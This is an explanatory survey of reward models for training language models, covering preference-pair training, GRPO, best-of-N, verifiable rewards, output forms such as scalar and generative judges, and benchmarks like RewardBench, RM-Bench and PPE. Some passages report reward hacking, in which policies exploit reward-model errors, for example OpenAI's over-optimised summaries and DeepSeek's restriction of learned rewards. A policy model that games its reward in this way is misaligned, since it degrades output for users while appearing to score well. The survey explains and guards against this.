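# Generalist reward models for language models, and how they are compared with earlier reward models

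## What a reward model does and what makes one generalist

A reward model takes a query and one or more responses to it, and returns a judgement of how good the responses are. Developers use that judgement to train a language model to give better answers, or to pick the best of several answers. Most reward models are themselves language models adapted for scoring. Early ones covered a single task, such as summarising posts from a web forum. A generalist reward model should handle any kind of query, including the many that have no reference answer to check against.

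### Why developers train on scores

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This makes it good at imitating text, but not yet a good assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the gap with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model trained only on next-word prediction, answered George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of office and stopped. The gap can also be harder to notice. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* pointed out in 2020 that a model that predicts what a person would write may make up facts when it is unsure.

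In some of the further training, developers collect good answers and train the model to copy them word by word. In training on scores, the model writes its own responses, something scores each one as a whole, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model therefore learns from bad answers as well as good ones. Lambert adds that this kind of training carries over to new domains far better than copying does.

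People cannot read and grade responses as fast as training requires. A small experiment in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) needed scores for about 61,000 responses in a single training run of roughly three hours. Instead, people (or another model) judge a limited set of responses once, and a reward model learns to extend those judgements to new ones.

### From preference pairs to a score

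Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same query, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Comparing responses avoids the need to define "helpful". Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) note in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that naming every dimension of quality in advance and scoring each one would be onerous, whereas a preference label captures an overall judgement without the reasons.

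OpenAI hired about 80 contractors for its summarisation work, who read two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. Labels can also come from a language model, mostly because human labels are expensive. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes 66,000 pairs that an earlier DeepSeek model labelled. The team queried that model four times per pair, randomly varied which response appeared as A and which as B, and averaged the four judgements. It kept only pairs whose two scores differed by more than 1, and kept chosen and rejected responses at comparable lengths so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, cautions that automated labels scale well but may lose some generality and fidelity to what people want.

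A label records only which response won, while training needs a number for each response. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, supplies the link. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength, which we can write as a score *r*, and that the probability of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_c - r_r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

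Here *r_c* and *r_r* are the scores of the chosen and the rejected response, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to making this loss small on average over all the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

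Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.20. If the labeller had picked the other response, the gap would be −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The larger loss leads to a much stronger correction, which raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's.

As Lambert describes, developers build a scalar reward model by adding a small layer to a language model. The layer computes a single number from the model's internal state at the last token, which is the final word or word-piece of the response. Developers usually train the model on a single pass through the preference data to avoid overfitting. Other reward models write an assessment in words, either before giving a number or instead of one.

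The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. Hasanaliyev and colleagues conclude that a reward model trained this way can in theory add a different arbitrary offset for every query, so its scores are safe to compare only among responses to the same query. Their experiments suggest that real reward models score more consistently across queries than this, although the loss does not guarantee a common scale. With one of the reward models they tried, a simple linear predictor that saw only the text of a query explained roughly half of the variation in the average score that a language model would earn (46% to 59% across five language models). The predictor should have failed if the offsets were truly arbitrary.

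### Reinforcement learning and best-of-N

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. It writes responses to a batch of queries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy's parameters to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy.

One widely used algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each query the policy writes a group of *G* responses, and the algorithm judges each response against the rest of its group. The quantity that drives the update is the advantage:

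$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Take four responses with scores 3, 1, 1 and −1. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The first response becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the middle two have no effect. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) gets its point of comparison from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which GRPO does not need. *DeepSeekMath* also notes that the method suits reward models trained on comparisons. It suits them because an arbitrary amount added to every score for a query drops out when the mean is subtracted. If a reward model gives all the responses in a group the same score, the numerators are all zero and the policy learns nothing about which was better.

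Best-of-N does not change the policy. The policy writes N responses to a query, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Each query therefore requires N times as much generation. Lambert notes that chat products use related techniques in their more expensive tiers. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses, which is called rejection sampling.

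In either use the reward model is a proxy, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. OpenAI tested this by training summarisation policies at increasing strengths of optimisation and having people rate the output. Beyond a certain point, more optimisation made the summaries worse. One heavily optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". This failure is commonly called reward hacking. A standard defence is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, which limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

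### Where a program can check the answer, and where it cannot

Developers can do without a reward model for some queries. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the policy's final answer with it, and if the query asks for code, a program can run tests. These rewards are called verifiable rewards, and *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that replaces the reward model with a checking function. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, advises making a task verifiable wherever possible. A checking program returns the same score every time, takes very little compute, and has fewer errors for the policy to exploit than a learned reward model.

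Results in mathematics support the advice. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards for correct final answers and a required format, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the team did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they were prone to reward hacking during large-scale training. But R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-domain questions, so the team used reward models for general queries when training the full R1 model. It limited them to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

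A checking program cannot judge some responses. Lambert, for example, asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and both wrote one. A program could count the lines, but there is no reference poem to compare them with, and two careful readers might disagree. The criteria also change with the query. Rhythm and imagery matter in a poem, while a letter of condolence needs tact and a travel plan needs correct opening hours. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that outside a few domains the criteria are more diverse and complex, and there is often no reference answer.

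Some queries fall between the two because they have a reference answer that can be worded in many acceptable ways. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a system that handles each kind of query separately. It matches exact answers by rule and runs code against tests. A learned model checks whether a free-form solution means the same as the reference, and a Bradley–Terry reward model scores responses to search tasks.

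Earlier comparisons could not show how much a policy loses by training only on what a program can check, because they changed the queries and the type of reward together. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. In each run, they trained the same 4-billion-parameter base model with the same algorithm on 5,000 queries from competition mathematics, questions in many (mostly scientific) fields, or open-ended chat. The reward came either from a verifier or from a single 8-billion-parameter reward model that was not given a reference answer. The last two columns below give win rates on two tests of open-ended conversation, in which a judge model compares the policy's answers with those of another model.

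| Queries | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many fields | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

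On MATH500, the choice between the reward model and the verifier hardly matters, though the verifier keeps a small lead on the harder AIME problems. In open-ended conversation, the verifier runs reach only about half the AlpacaEval score of the chat run. Using the reward model on mathematics queries adds only four points, presumably because there is little to prefer in such answers beyond their correctness. One reservation is that the judge in the conversation tests is a language model, whose preferences may overlap with the reward model's. The chat-trained policy also writes longer answers, but this does not explain the gap, which persists on Arena-Hard (77.0 against 62.8) after a correction for length and formatting. The near tie in mathematics is encouraging for anyone who wants one reward model for everything, since a model built from preferences had evidently learned a good deal about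 correctness.

### What "generalist" asks for

Earlier reward models covered narrower tasks. The one OpenAI built in 2020 judged only summaries. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with it on Reddit posts beat a 12-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation, and the resulting policies also summarised news articles well. But the reward model also learned its labellers' tendency to prefer longer summaries, and the policies drifted to the maximum length allowed. Around 2022, reward models broadened to judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of chat assistants. Hasanaliyev and colleagues trace the development from these narrow notions of quality to general-purpose reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* still used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, the latter trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. Each general query belonged to either the helpfulness or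 the safety dataset, which determined which model scored it.

Liu and colleagues, who built a reward model called DeepSeek-GRM that writes its own criteria before it judges, list four demands:

1. The reward model accepts different kinds of input: a single response, a pair, or many.
2. It gives accurate rewards in varied domains.
3. Its rewards improve when it spends more computation at the moment of judging.
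4. Its training has taught it ways of judging that make the extra computation pay.

The first two define generality. The uses described above depend on flexible input. DeepSeek-R1's training drew 16 responses per question, and a reward model that can only choose the better of two would need 120 comparisons to cover every pair. It also could not rate a single response on its own, as a safety check must. Accuracy across domains is harder to define, because a sum has a right answer, while accuracy in judging a poem can only mean agreeing with whoever supplied the labels. OpenAI acknowledged in 2020 that its method does not determine what good behaviour is, and argued that where people disagree, the labellers should include members of the groups a model will affect. A reward model that covers more domains encounters more of these disagreements.

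The other two demands concern scaling. A reward model can use more computation by sampling several judgements of the same responses and combining them, but this helps only if the judgements differ. A scalar reward model generally returns the same number each time, so repeated sampling adds no information. Varied judgements don't help either if the additional ones are no better than noise, so the fourth demand concerns training. According to Liu and colleagues, few earlier training methods had addressed this, and the gains from extra sampling had been marginal.

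Only the first two demands on the list determine whether a reward model is a generalist. A scalar reward model trained on broad enough data could meet both and still be a generalist, even if it failed the third. A judge of mathematical proofs that improved steadily with more samples would meet the last two, but it would not be a generalist because it covers only one domain.

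## Ways a reward model can express its judgement

The form of a reward model's output and its scoring pattern largely determine what it can do. The output can be a number, a written critique or both, and the model can either score each response or pick the better of two. Liu and colleagues sort existing methods by these two design choices. They then check whether each method accepts flexible input and produces better rewards when given more computation, which are two of their requirements for a generalist reward model.

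### Output and scoring pattern

Let *x* be the query, *y₁* to *yₙ* the responses, *S* one or more numbers and *C* a critique. The output *R* of a reward model takes one of three forms:

$$R = \begin{cases} S & \text{scalar} \\ (S, C) & \text{semi-scalar} \\ C & \text{generative} \end{cases}$$

A further step extracts the verdict from *R*. Pointwise scoring yields a score for every response, while pairwise scoring yields only the preferred response *ŷ*:

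$$\text{pointwise: } (S_1, \dots, S_n) = f_{\text{point}}(R) \qquad \text{pairwise: } \hat{y} = f_{\text{pair}}(R)$$

"Pointwise" refers only to the result. A pointwise model can still read all the responses together before it scores each one.

An invented example helps to compare the methods. A baker asks, "My sourdough loaf came out dense. What went wrong?" and receives three responses:

- Response A suggests that the dough did not rise for long enough, and explains how to check by pressing it with a finger.
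- Response B lists four common causes, all correct, but gives no way to tell which one applies.
- Response C blames an expired packet of dried yeast, which the loaf does not contain.

A is slightly better than B, and C is wrong. The scores for these responses below are also invented.

### Numbers without a critique

The Bradley–Terry model is scalar and pointwise. It takes the query with one response at a time and computes a score, *Sᵢ = r(x, yᵢ)*, in a single forward pass (one run of the text through the network). Responses A, B and C might score 1.8, 1.6 and −0.9. By the Bradley–Terry formula, A is preferred to B with probability 0.55 and to C with probability 0.94. Exact ties almost never occur, although a user could treat a gap as small as 0.2 as a tie. Running the model again gives the same three scores.

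PairRM is scalar and pairwise. It goes back to a ranking model that Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, designed for choosing among the outputs of 11 language models. They argued that such outputs often differ only subtly, and that even people struggle to judge quality without a direct comparison. Their model therefore reads the query and two responses together and computes one number for the pair:

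$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} y_1 & \text{if } S > 0 \\ y_2 & \text{if } S < 0 \end{cases}$$

The order of the two responses can affect the result. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to reduce this, and ran every pair both ways when ranking. For the baker's question, the six runs might give these values of *S*:

| Shown first | A second | B second | C second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.3 | 2.1 |
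| B | −0.1 | – | 1.9 |
| C | −2.3 | −2.0 | – |

A consistent model would have given −0.3 for B against A. To rank the responses, Jiang and colleagues add up the scores in each response's row and subtract those in its column, which gives A 4.8, B 3.5 and C −8.3. The full table takes *N*(*N* − 1) runs, or 240 for a group of 16 responses. Another method needs fewer runs because it compares only the winner of each comparison with the next response. For the same group, it takes 15 comparisons, or 30 runs if each pair is compared in both orders, but it finds only the best response. Like any pairwise model, PairRM cannot rate a response without another to compare it with.

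### A critique followed by a number

A scalar model has to do all its reasoning within one forward pass. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, gave their model, CLoud, room to reason in words first. It writes a critique of one response, and a small added layer then computes a score from the query, the response and the critique:

$$C_i \sim p(C \mid x, y_i), \qquad S_i = r(x, y_i, C_i)$$

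The symbol ~ means that the model samples the critique, so the wording can change between runs. For response B, CLoud might write that the causes are correct but that the baker cannot tell which one applies, and give a score of 0.9. A second critique might raise a different point and lead to a score of 0.8.

To train CLoud, the team used a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, to write critiques of the responses in a set of preference pairs, and fine-tuned CLoud to imitate them. The team then replaced those critiques with CLoud's own and trained the scoring layer on them with the Bradley–Terry loss. The replacement matters because the layer receives only CLoud's own critiques in use. Training the layer on Llama's critiques instead lowered win rates in best-of-16 tests by 3.31 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter version and 1.56 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

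On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 preference pairs, CLoud was more accurate than scalar models built on the same base models, by 4.65 points at the smaller size and 5.84 at the larger. The advantage shrank to 1.84 and 0.89 points when Ankner and colleagues used the scores for best-of-16 selection. The largest gain from averaging the scores from several critiques was 0.70 points, on reasoning tasks. Liu and colleagues built their own version and found that its score barely changed even when the critique changed a lot.

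A language model can also produce a number without an added layer. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a verdict token can serve as the score. If the prompt shows responses A and B and asks which is better, the score is

$$S = P(\text{"A"} \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

If a reward model gave "A" a probability of 0.56 and "B" a probability of 0.42, those numbers would show a narrow preference that a one-letter verdict would not. Liu and colleagues classify judging by these probabilities as semi-scalar, while *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as generative.

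The same idea works for single responses. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trained models to answer whether a solution to a problem is correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the solution's score. The score is the same every time if the model answers immediately, but if it writes out its reasoning first, the score depends on that reasoning and can vary between samples.

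An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how written reasoning can help. A solution to a school arithmetic problem gave a total of $8 for two discounted streaming services, overlooking that *each* had cost $10 before the discount. A scalar verifier scored the solution 0.999. The verifier that reasoned in writing found the mistake, and its average score over several attempts was 0.0015. When Zhang and colleagues used this kind of verifier to choose among solutions to school mathematics problems by Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. These problems have definite answers, so the result does not show that the method works as well for open-ended queries.

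### Verdicts in words

In the method known as LLM-as-a-judge, a general language model receives a prompt asking it to evaluate responses. In the pairwise version it compares two responses in writing and ends with a verdict, which a program extracts from the text:

$$\hat{y} = y_{f_{\text{extract}}(C)}$$

For the baker's question, the judge might write that both responses are accurate but that A is easier to act on, and choose A. In another sample, it might give more weight to B's coverage and choose B. Ranking all three responses takes three comparisons, or six if the judge compares each pair in both orders.

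In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the order of two answers affects a judge's verdict. They generated pairs of similar answers with the same model and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude v1 for 23.8%. The test was hard because some pairs were nearly indistinguishable, and all three judges are now old. The researchers' remedy was to run both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts disagreed, which can still be used with any pairwise judge.

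Zheng and colleagues' prompt also let the judge declare a tie directly, whereas the pairwise form in Liu and colleagues' comparison always picks a winner. Zheng and colleagues also tried asking the judge to grade a single answer, so the term "LLM-as-a-judge" can refer to either comparing answers or grading them one at a time. They warned that single grades may miss subtle differences between answers and may shift more than pairwise judgements when the judge model changes.

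The last form is generative and pointwise, and Liu and colleagues chose it for DeepSeek-GRM. The model reads any number of responses, writes one critique covering all of them, and ends with a whole number from 1 to 10 for each:

$$(S_1, \dots, S_n) = f_{\text{extract}}(C), \qquad S_i \in \{1, \dots, 10\}$$

One sample might give A 8, B 8 and C 2, a tie for first place. Another might emphasise practical advice and give 9, 7 and 2. Ties are common because there are only ten possible scores, but adding up the scores from several samples gives finer distinctions. Wu notes that the text can also be useful, because it can explain the score and suggest how to improve the response.

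The table compares the six forms on the baker's question. "Token probability" here means the pairwise version.

| Form | Rates one response? | Work to rank all three | Can express a tie? | Result when sampled again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Yes, but on no fixed scale | 3 forward passes | Only as a small gap | Identical |
| PairRM | No | 6 forward passes | Only as a small gap | Identical |
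| CLoud | Yes, but on no fixed scale | 3 critiques | Only as a small gap | New critique, similar score |
| LLM-as-a-judge, pairwise | No | 3 to 6 written comparisons | If the prompt allows it, or if the two orders disagree | Winner may change |
| Token probability | No | 3 to 6 forward passes | As near-equal probabilities | Identical, unless the model reasons in writing first |
| Generative, 1 to 10 | Yes | 1 critique | Yes | Scores may change |

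### One response, many responses and a reference answer

Liu and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-GRM is as flexible in practice as its form suggests. To test it on many responses, they used the part of the RMB benchmark in which each query has several responses and the model must find the best one. In one setting, the model was given the best response paired with each of the others in turn, and had to judge every pair correctly. In the other, it was given the whole list at once. Accuracy on helpfulness was 62.1% with pairs and 62.3% with the list, and accuracy on harmlessness was 57.5% with pairs and 57.0% with the list. Only the list setting is realistic, because someone choosing among new responses doesn't know in advance which one is best and can't put it in every pair. The list also takes one call per query, while pairs take *n* − 1 calls for *n* responses.

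The ReaLMistake benchmark tests whether a model can detect errors in a single response. It measures the chance that a sound response scores higher than a flawed one, so guessing gives 50%. DeepSeek-GRM reached 72.2%, a Bradley–Terry model built on the same base reached 69.3%, and the instruction-tuned version of that base reached 65.8%. A scalar model can evidently do this task even though its scores have no fixed scale. The 2.9-point gap between DeepSeek-GRM and the Bradley–Terry model may not come from the form of output, since DeepSeek-GRM's training included ratings of single responses and the Bradley–Terry model's did not.

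The third test supplied the correct answer along with the responses. It used PPE Correctness, a benchmark in which one response of each pair is objectively right and the other wrong. DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6%:

| Subject | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 55.6 | 99.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 64.8 | 98.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 68.8 | 97.5 |
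| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 50.1 | 86.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 59.8 | 75.9 |

On programming, the model did no better than chance without the reference. With a reference, much of the task becomes checking whether two answers match, so the high scores are weak evidence of how well the model evaluates a response without one. They show that one model can switch between judging open-ended queries and checking answers. Zheng and colleagues had found a similar effect with GPT-4 as the judge. In 20 trials on mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the default prompt, 6 times when prompted to reason step by step, and 3 times with a reference answer.

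### Accuracy and cost

Liu and colleagues also built a model of nearly every form from the same base, Gemma-2-27B, using as much of the same training data as each form allowed. With a single judgement per item, the pairwise judge averaged 67.8 over four benchmarks, Bradley–Terry 68.6, CLoud 68.7, PairRM 69.0 and DeepSeek-GRM 69.9. The range is narrow, and the order within it is uncertain. On RewardBench, the published totals for Bradley–Terry and PairRM each equal the average of the other model's category scores, so the paper seems to have swapped either the totals or the category scores. If it swapped the totals, Bradley–Terry's four-benchmark average rises to 70.0, about level with DeepSeek-GRM.

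The scores differ more within individual domains than on average. On PPE Correctness, Bradley–Terry scored 66.7 and DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8. On RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, Bradley–Terry scored 57.9 and DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.0. The form of the output, together with the training that goes with it, therefore seems to affect what a model judges well more than how well it does overall.

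The forms differ far more in how much computation they need. A scalar model needs one forward pass per response, while a generative model needs one for each token it writes, and a critique often runs to hundreds of tokens. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter model that can judge a pair of responses either with a single token or after writing out its reasoning. The one-token verdict took 0.12 seconds and the reasoned one 27 seconds, about 230 times as long. At these speeds, 61,000 judgements (the number of responses in the small training run described earlier) would take two hours or 19 days if made one after another, and less if many ran in parallel.

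Scalar scoring can also become cheaper. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built a scalar model for queries with images or video that reads all the responses in one sequence and scores each at its last token. Its loss extends the Bradley–Terry loss from two responses to *N*:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{S_{\text{best}}}}{e^{S_1} + \dots + e^{S_N}}$$

With four responses, the model was up to 3.9 times faster than one that scored them separately, mainly because it processed the image or video only once. It can also compare responses, but each score can draw only on earlier responses, so the first is scored without any comparison. The effect of joint reading on accuracy depends on the base model. In tests by Yang and colleagues, joint reading raised the average over six benchmarks from 54.0 to 64.8 with one base model. With another, the average rose only from 63.0 to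 65.1, and separate scoring was better on three of the six benchmarks.

### Combining quick and written judgements

Many comparisons are easy enough that a written critique adds nothing. Wu and colleagues' fast-slow model gives a quick verdict first and reasons in writing only if that verdict is uncertain. It reads two responses and computes the probabilities of "A" and "B" as its first token. The program then checks the gap between these probabilities and a second measure, which drops when too much probability goes to irrelevant tokens. If both fall below thresholds set from the training data, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which the model has learned to follow with step-by-step reasoning before choosing A or B. The threshold for the gap is 0.642 in the 8-billion-parameter version. Sourdough responses A and C might get probabilities of 0.97 and 0.02, so the model would stop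 there. A and B might get 0.56 and 0.42, so the model would reason in writing if the second measure was also below its threshold.

The same network learns both modes. It first trains on preference pairs, with a Bradley–Terry loss applied to the two token probabilities. It then trains with GRPO to reason, and is rewarded for reaching the right verdict. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy on three benchmarks, the last made up of difficult pairs in which one choice is objectively correct.

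| Mode | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Always reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Combined | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| Tokens saved by combining | 39.1% | 22.3% | 6.2% | 22.5% |

The combined mode is as accurate as reasoning every time and uses 22.5% fewer tokens. It saves little on the hardest benchmark, where few quick verdicts have high enough confidence to skip the reasoning. Reasoning can also introduce errors. On JudgeBench, it corrected a wrong quick verdict in 25.7% of cases but replaced a right one with a wrong one in 18.1%.

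These savings are relative to a model that always reasons. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on the same base model, averaged 83.2 on the three benchmarks without generating any text. However, its developers trained it on about 20 million preference labels, compared with 20,000 examples for the fast-slow model. The fast-slow model also has the usual limits of a pairwise model.

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes E-GRM, a reward model that reasons at length only when too many of its short answers disagree. It first writes several short answers in parallel and returns the most common one if at least 80% agree. Otherwise it writes several longer chains of reasoning, and a small scalar model picks the best. Xue and colleagues found that about 58% of benchmark items needed only the short answers. Each of those items still requires several generations, so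 the short route uses more compute than a single scalar pass.

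## How reward-model benchmarks are built and scored

A benchmark for reward models is a fixed set of queries with responses that someone has already labelled better or worse. The reward model judges the responses without seeing the labels, and a program counts how often the two agree. With one chosen and one rejected response per query, the benchmark accuracy over *M* items is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[r(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r(x_i, y_{r,i})\right]$$

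Each pair adds 1 to the sum if the chosen response gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. For a pairwise judge, the program checks which response the judge picked. Random guessing gives an average accuracy of 50%.

Benchmarks differ in where the queries and responses come from, what the labels record, and how many rejected responses the chosen one has to beat. These choices affect scores so much that 70% can be strong on one benchmark and weak on another.

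### RewardBench and its easy pairs

Lambert and colleagues published RewardBench, the first widely used reward-model benchmark, in 2024. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes its contents: 2,985 queries with two responses each, in four categories (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning). Many pairs come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two tests of chat models, and people checked the labels. Other pairs contrast correct code with buggy code, or a justified refusal with an unsafe answer.

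Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that builders of this kind of benchmark often save effort by taking the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then score well by recognising the strong model's style, without detecting what is wrong with the other response. Several later benchmarks therefore take both responses from the same model.

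### Labels that record correctness

One way to label a pair is to ensure that one response is right and the other wrong, as RM-Bench does for 1,327 queries: 529 in mathematics, 441 in safety, 228 in programming and 129 in chat. For mathematics and programming, Liu, Yao and colleagues sampled several answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and used known answers or unit tests to find a right one and a wrong one. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own answers, and people verified both versions. For safety, the right response is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer if it only sounds alarming ("How to kill an enemy in Video Game?").

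*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) was designed to contain pairs of answers that are hard for a strong judge to tell apart. Tan and colleagues reasoned that if a model answers a question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, it will also struggle to distinguish its own right and wrong answers. They sampled GPT-4o repeatedly on difficult questions and kept only the questions with mixed results. A second model checked for answers that had failed only because of their formatting. The benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this method may make the benchmark especially hard for GPT-4o itself.

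A language model judges each JudgeBench pair twice, once with the responses in each order. It passes if it picks the right response both times, or once with a tie the other time. A judge that guessed independently each time would pass a quarter of the items, and one that always picked the first response would pass none. A scalar model with random scores would pass half, because the order does not affect its scores. The same JudgeBench score is therefore further above chance for a language model judge than for a scalar model.

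One half of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, records whether responses are correct. That half's 2,555 queries come from five existing tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and following instructions. For each query, one of four language models wrote 32 responses, and a program marked each one right or wrong. The team dropped nearly all queries on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right.

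With the 32 responses, the benchmark can imitate best-of-N more closely than with a single pair. Frick and colleagues have the reward model choose among *K* responses, for every *K* from 1 to 32, and plot how often it chooses a correct one. They report the curve's highest point, its end point and its distance from the best possible choice. On the programming questions, the curves of many reward models fall as *K* grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong response that the reward model scores too highly. For judges that cannot easily handle 32 responses at once, they also draw five pairs per query, each with one right and one wrong response, and compute ordinary accuracy.

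Correctness labels do not remove every shortcut. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, prefers longer responses. It was right on only 31% of the programming pairs. Reversing its choices would give about 69%, more than 14 of the 15 reward models and judges in the same comparison. A model could therefore score well on this part of PPE by preferring short answers, without being able to judge code.

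### Labels that record preference

Many queries have no right answer, so their labels must come from people's preferences. PPE's other half uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous language models a question and choose the better reply. This half contains 16,038 comparisons between responses from 20 models, made by 6,120 people in more than 121 languages. Accuracy is the share of votes that the reward model matches, excluding ties. Frick and colleagues also use the reward model's choices to rank the 20 models and measure how closely this ranking matches the one from human votes. A reward model could do well on the ranking while missing many individual votes, since errors in opposite directions cancel out.

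In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) took their labels from a language model. They sorted about 3,200 queries, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, into 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Fourteen language models wrote the responses. GPT-4 Turbo listed five features that a good response to each query should have, then scored every response on a five-point scale. The team formed more than 18,000 pairs of responses with different scores, leaving out pairs more than 2.5 points apart as too easy.

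RMB also has best-of-N items, in which the reward model must prefer the winning response to every losing response on a list. On helpfulness, GPT-4o got 81.5% of the pairs right but only 63.9% of the lists. It had the highest overall score at publication, 73.8%, although it may have benefited from being closely related to the model that supplied the labels.

A high score means less when people disagree with the benchmark's preference labels. When Zhou, Zheng and colleagues asked three people to judge 200 sampled pairs, they agreed with the RMB label in 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. A reward model that matched every label would agree with these people only about three-quarters of the time. Agreement with RewardBench's labels was about the same on helpfulness, at 74.8%, but higher on harmlessness, at 89.1%, where the labels depend only on whether the model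 should have refused.

Human preference labels can also be wrong, because people make mistakes on hard questions. Tan and colleagues argue that annotators who cannot check a difficult proof may choose the longer or more plausible version. They propose that a judge comparing two responses should first check whether each follows the instructions, then whether each is correct, and consider style only if both pass. For example, if someone asks for the capital of Spain, "1+1=2" should lose to "Barcelona" even though it is true, because "Barcelona" is a wrong answer to the question and "1+1=2" doesn't address it.

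Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, found that judges that disagree on which response is better mostly agree on the responses' individual qualities but weight them differently. They had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity, detail and correctness. Excluding two judges that were strongly affected by response order, judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one example, the remaining 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, although all of them rated the same plan as more specific.

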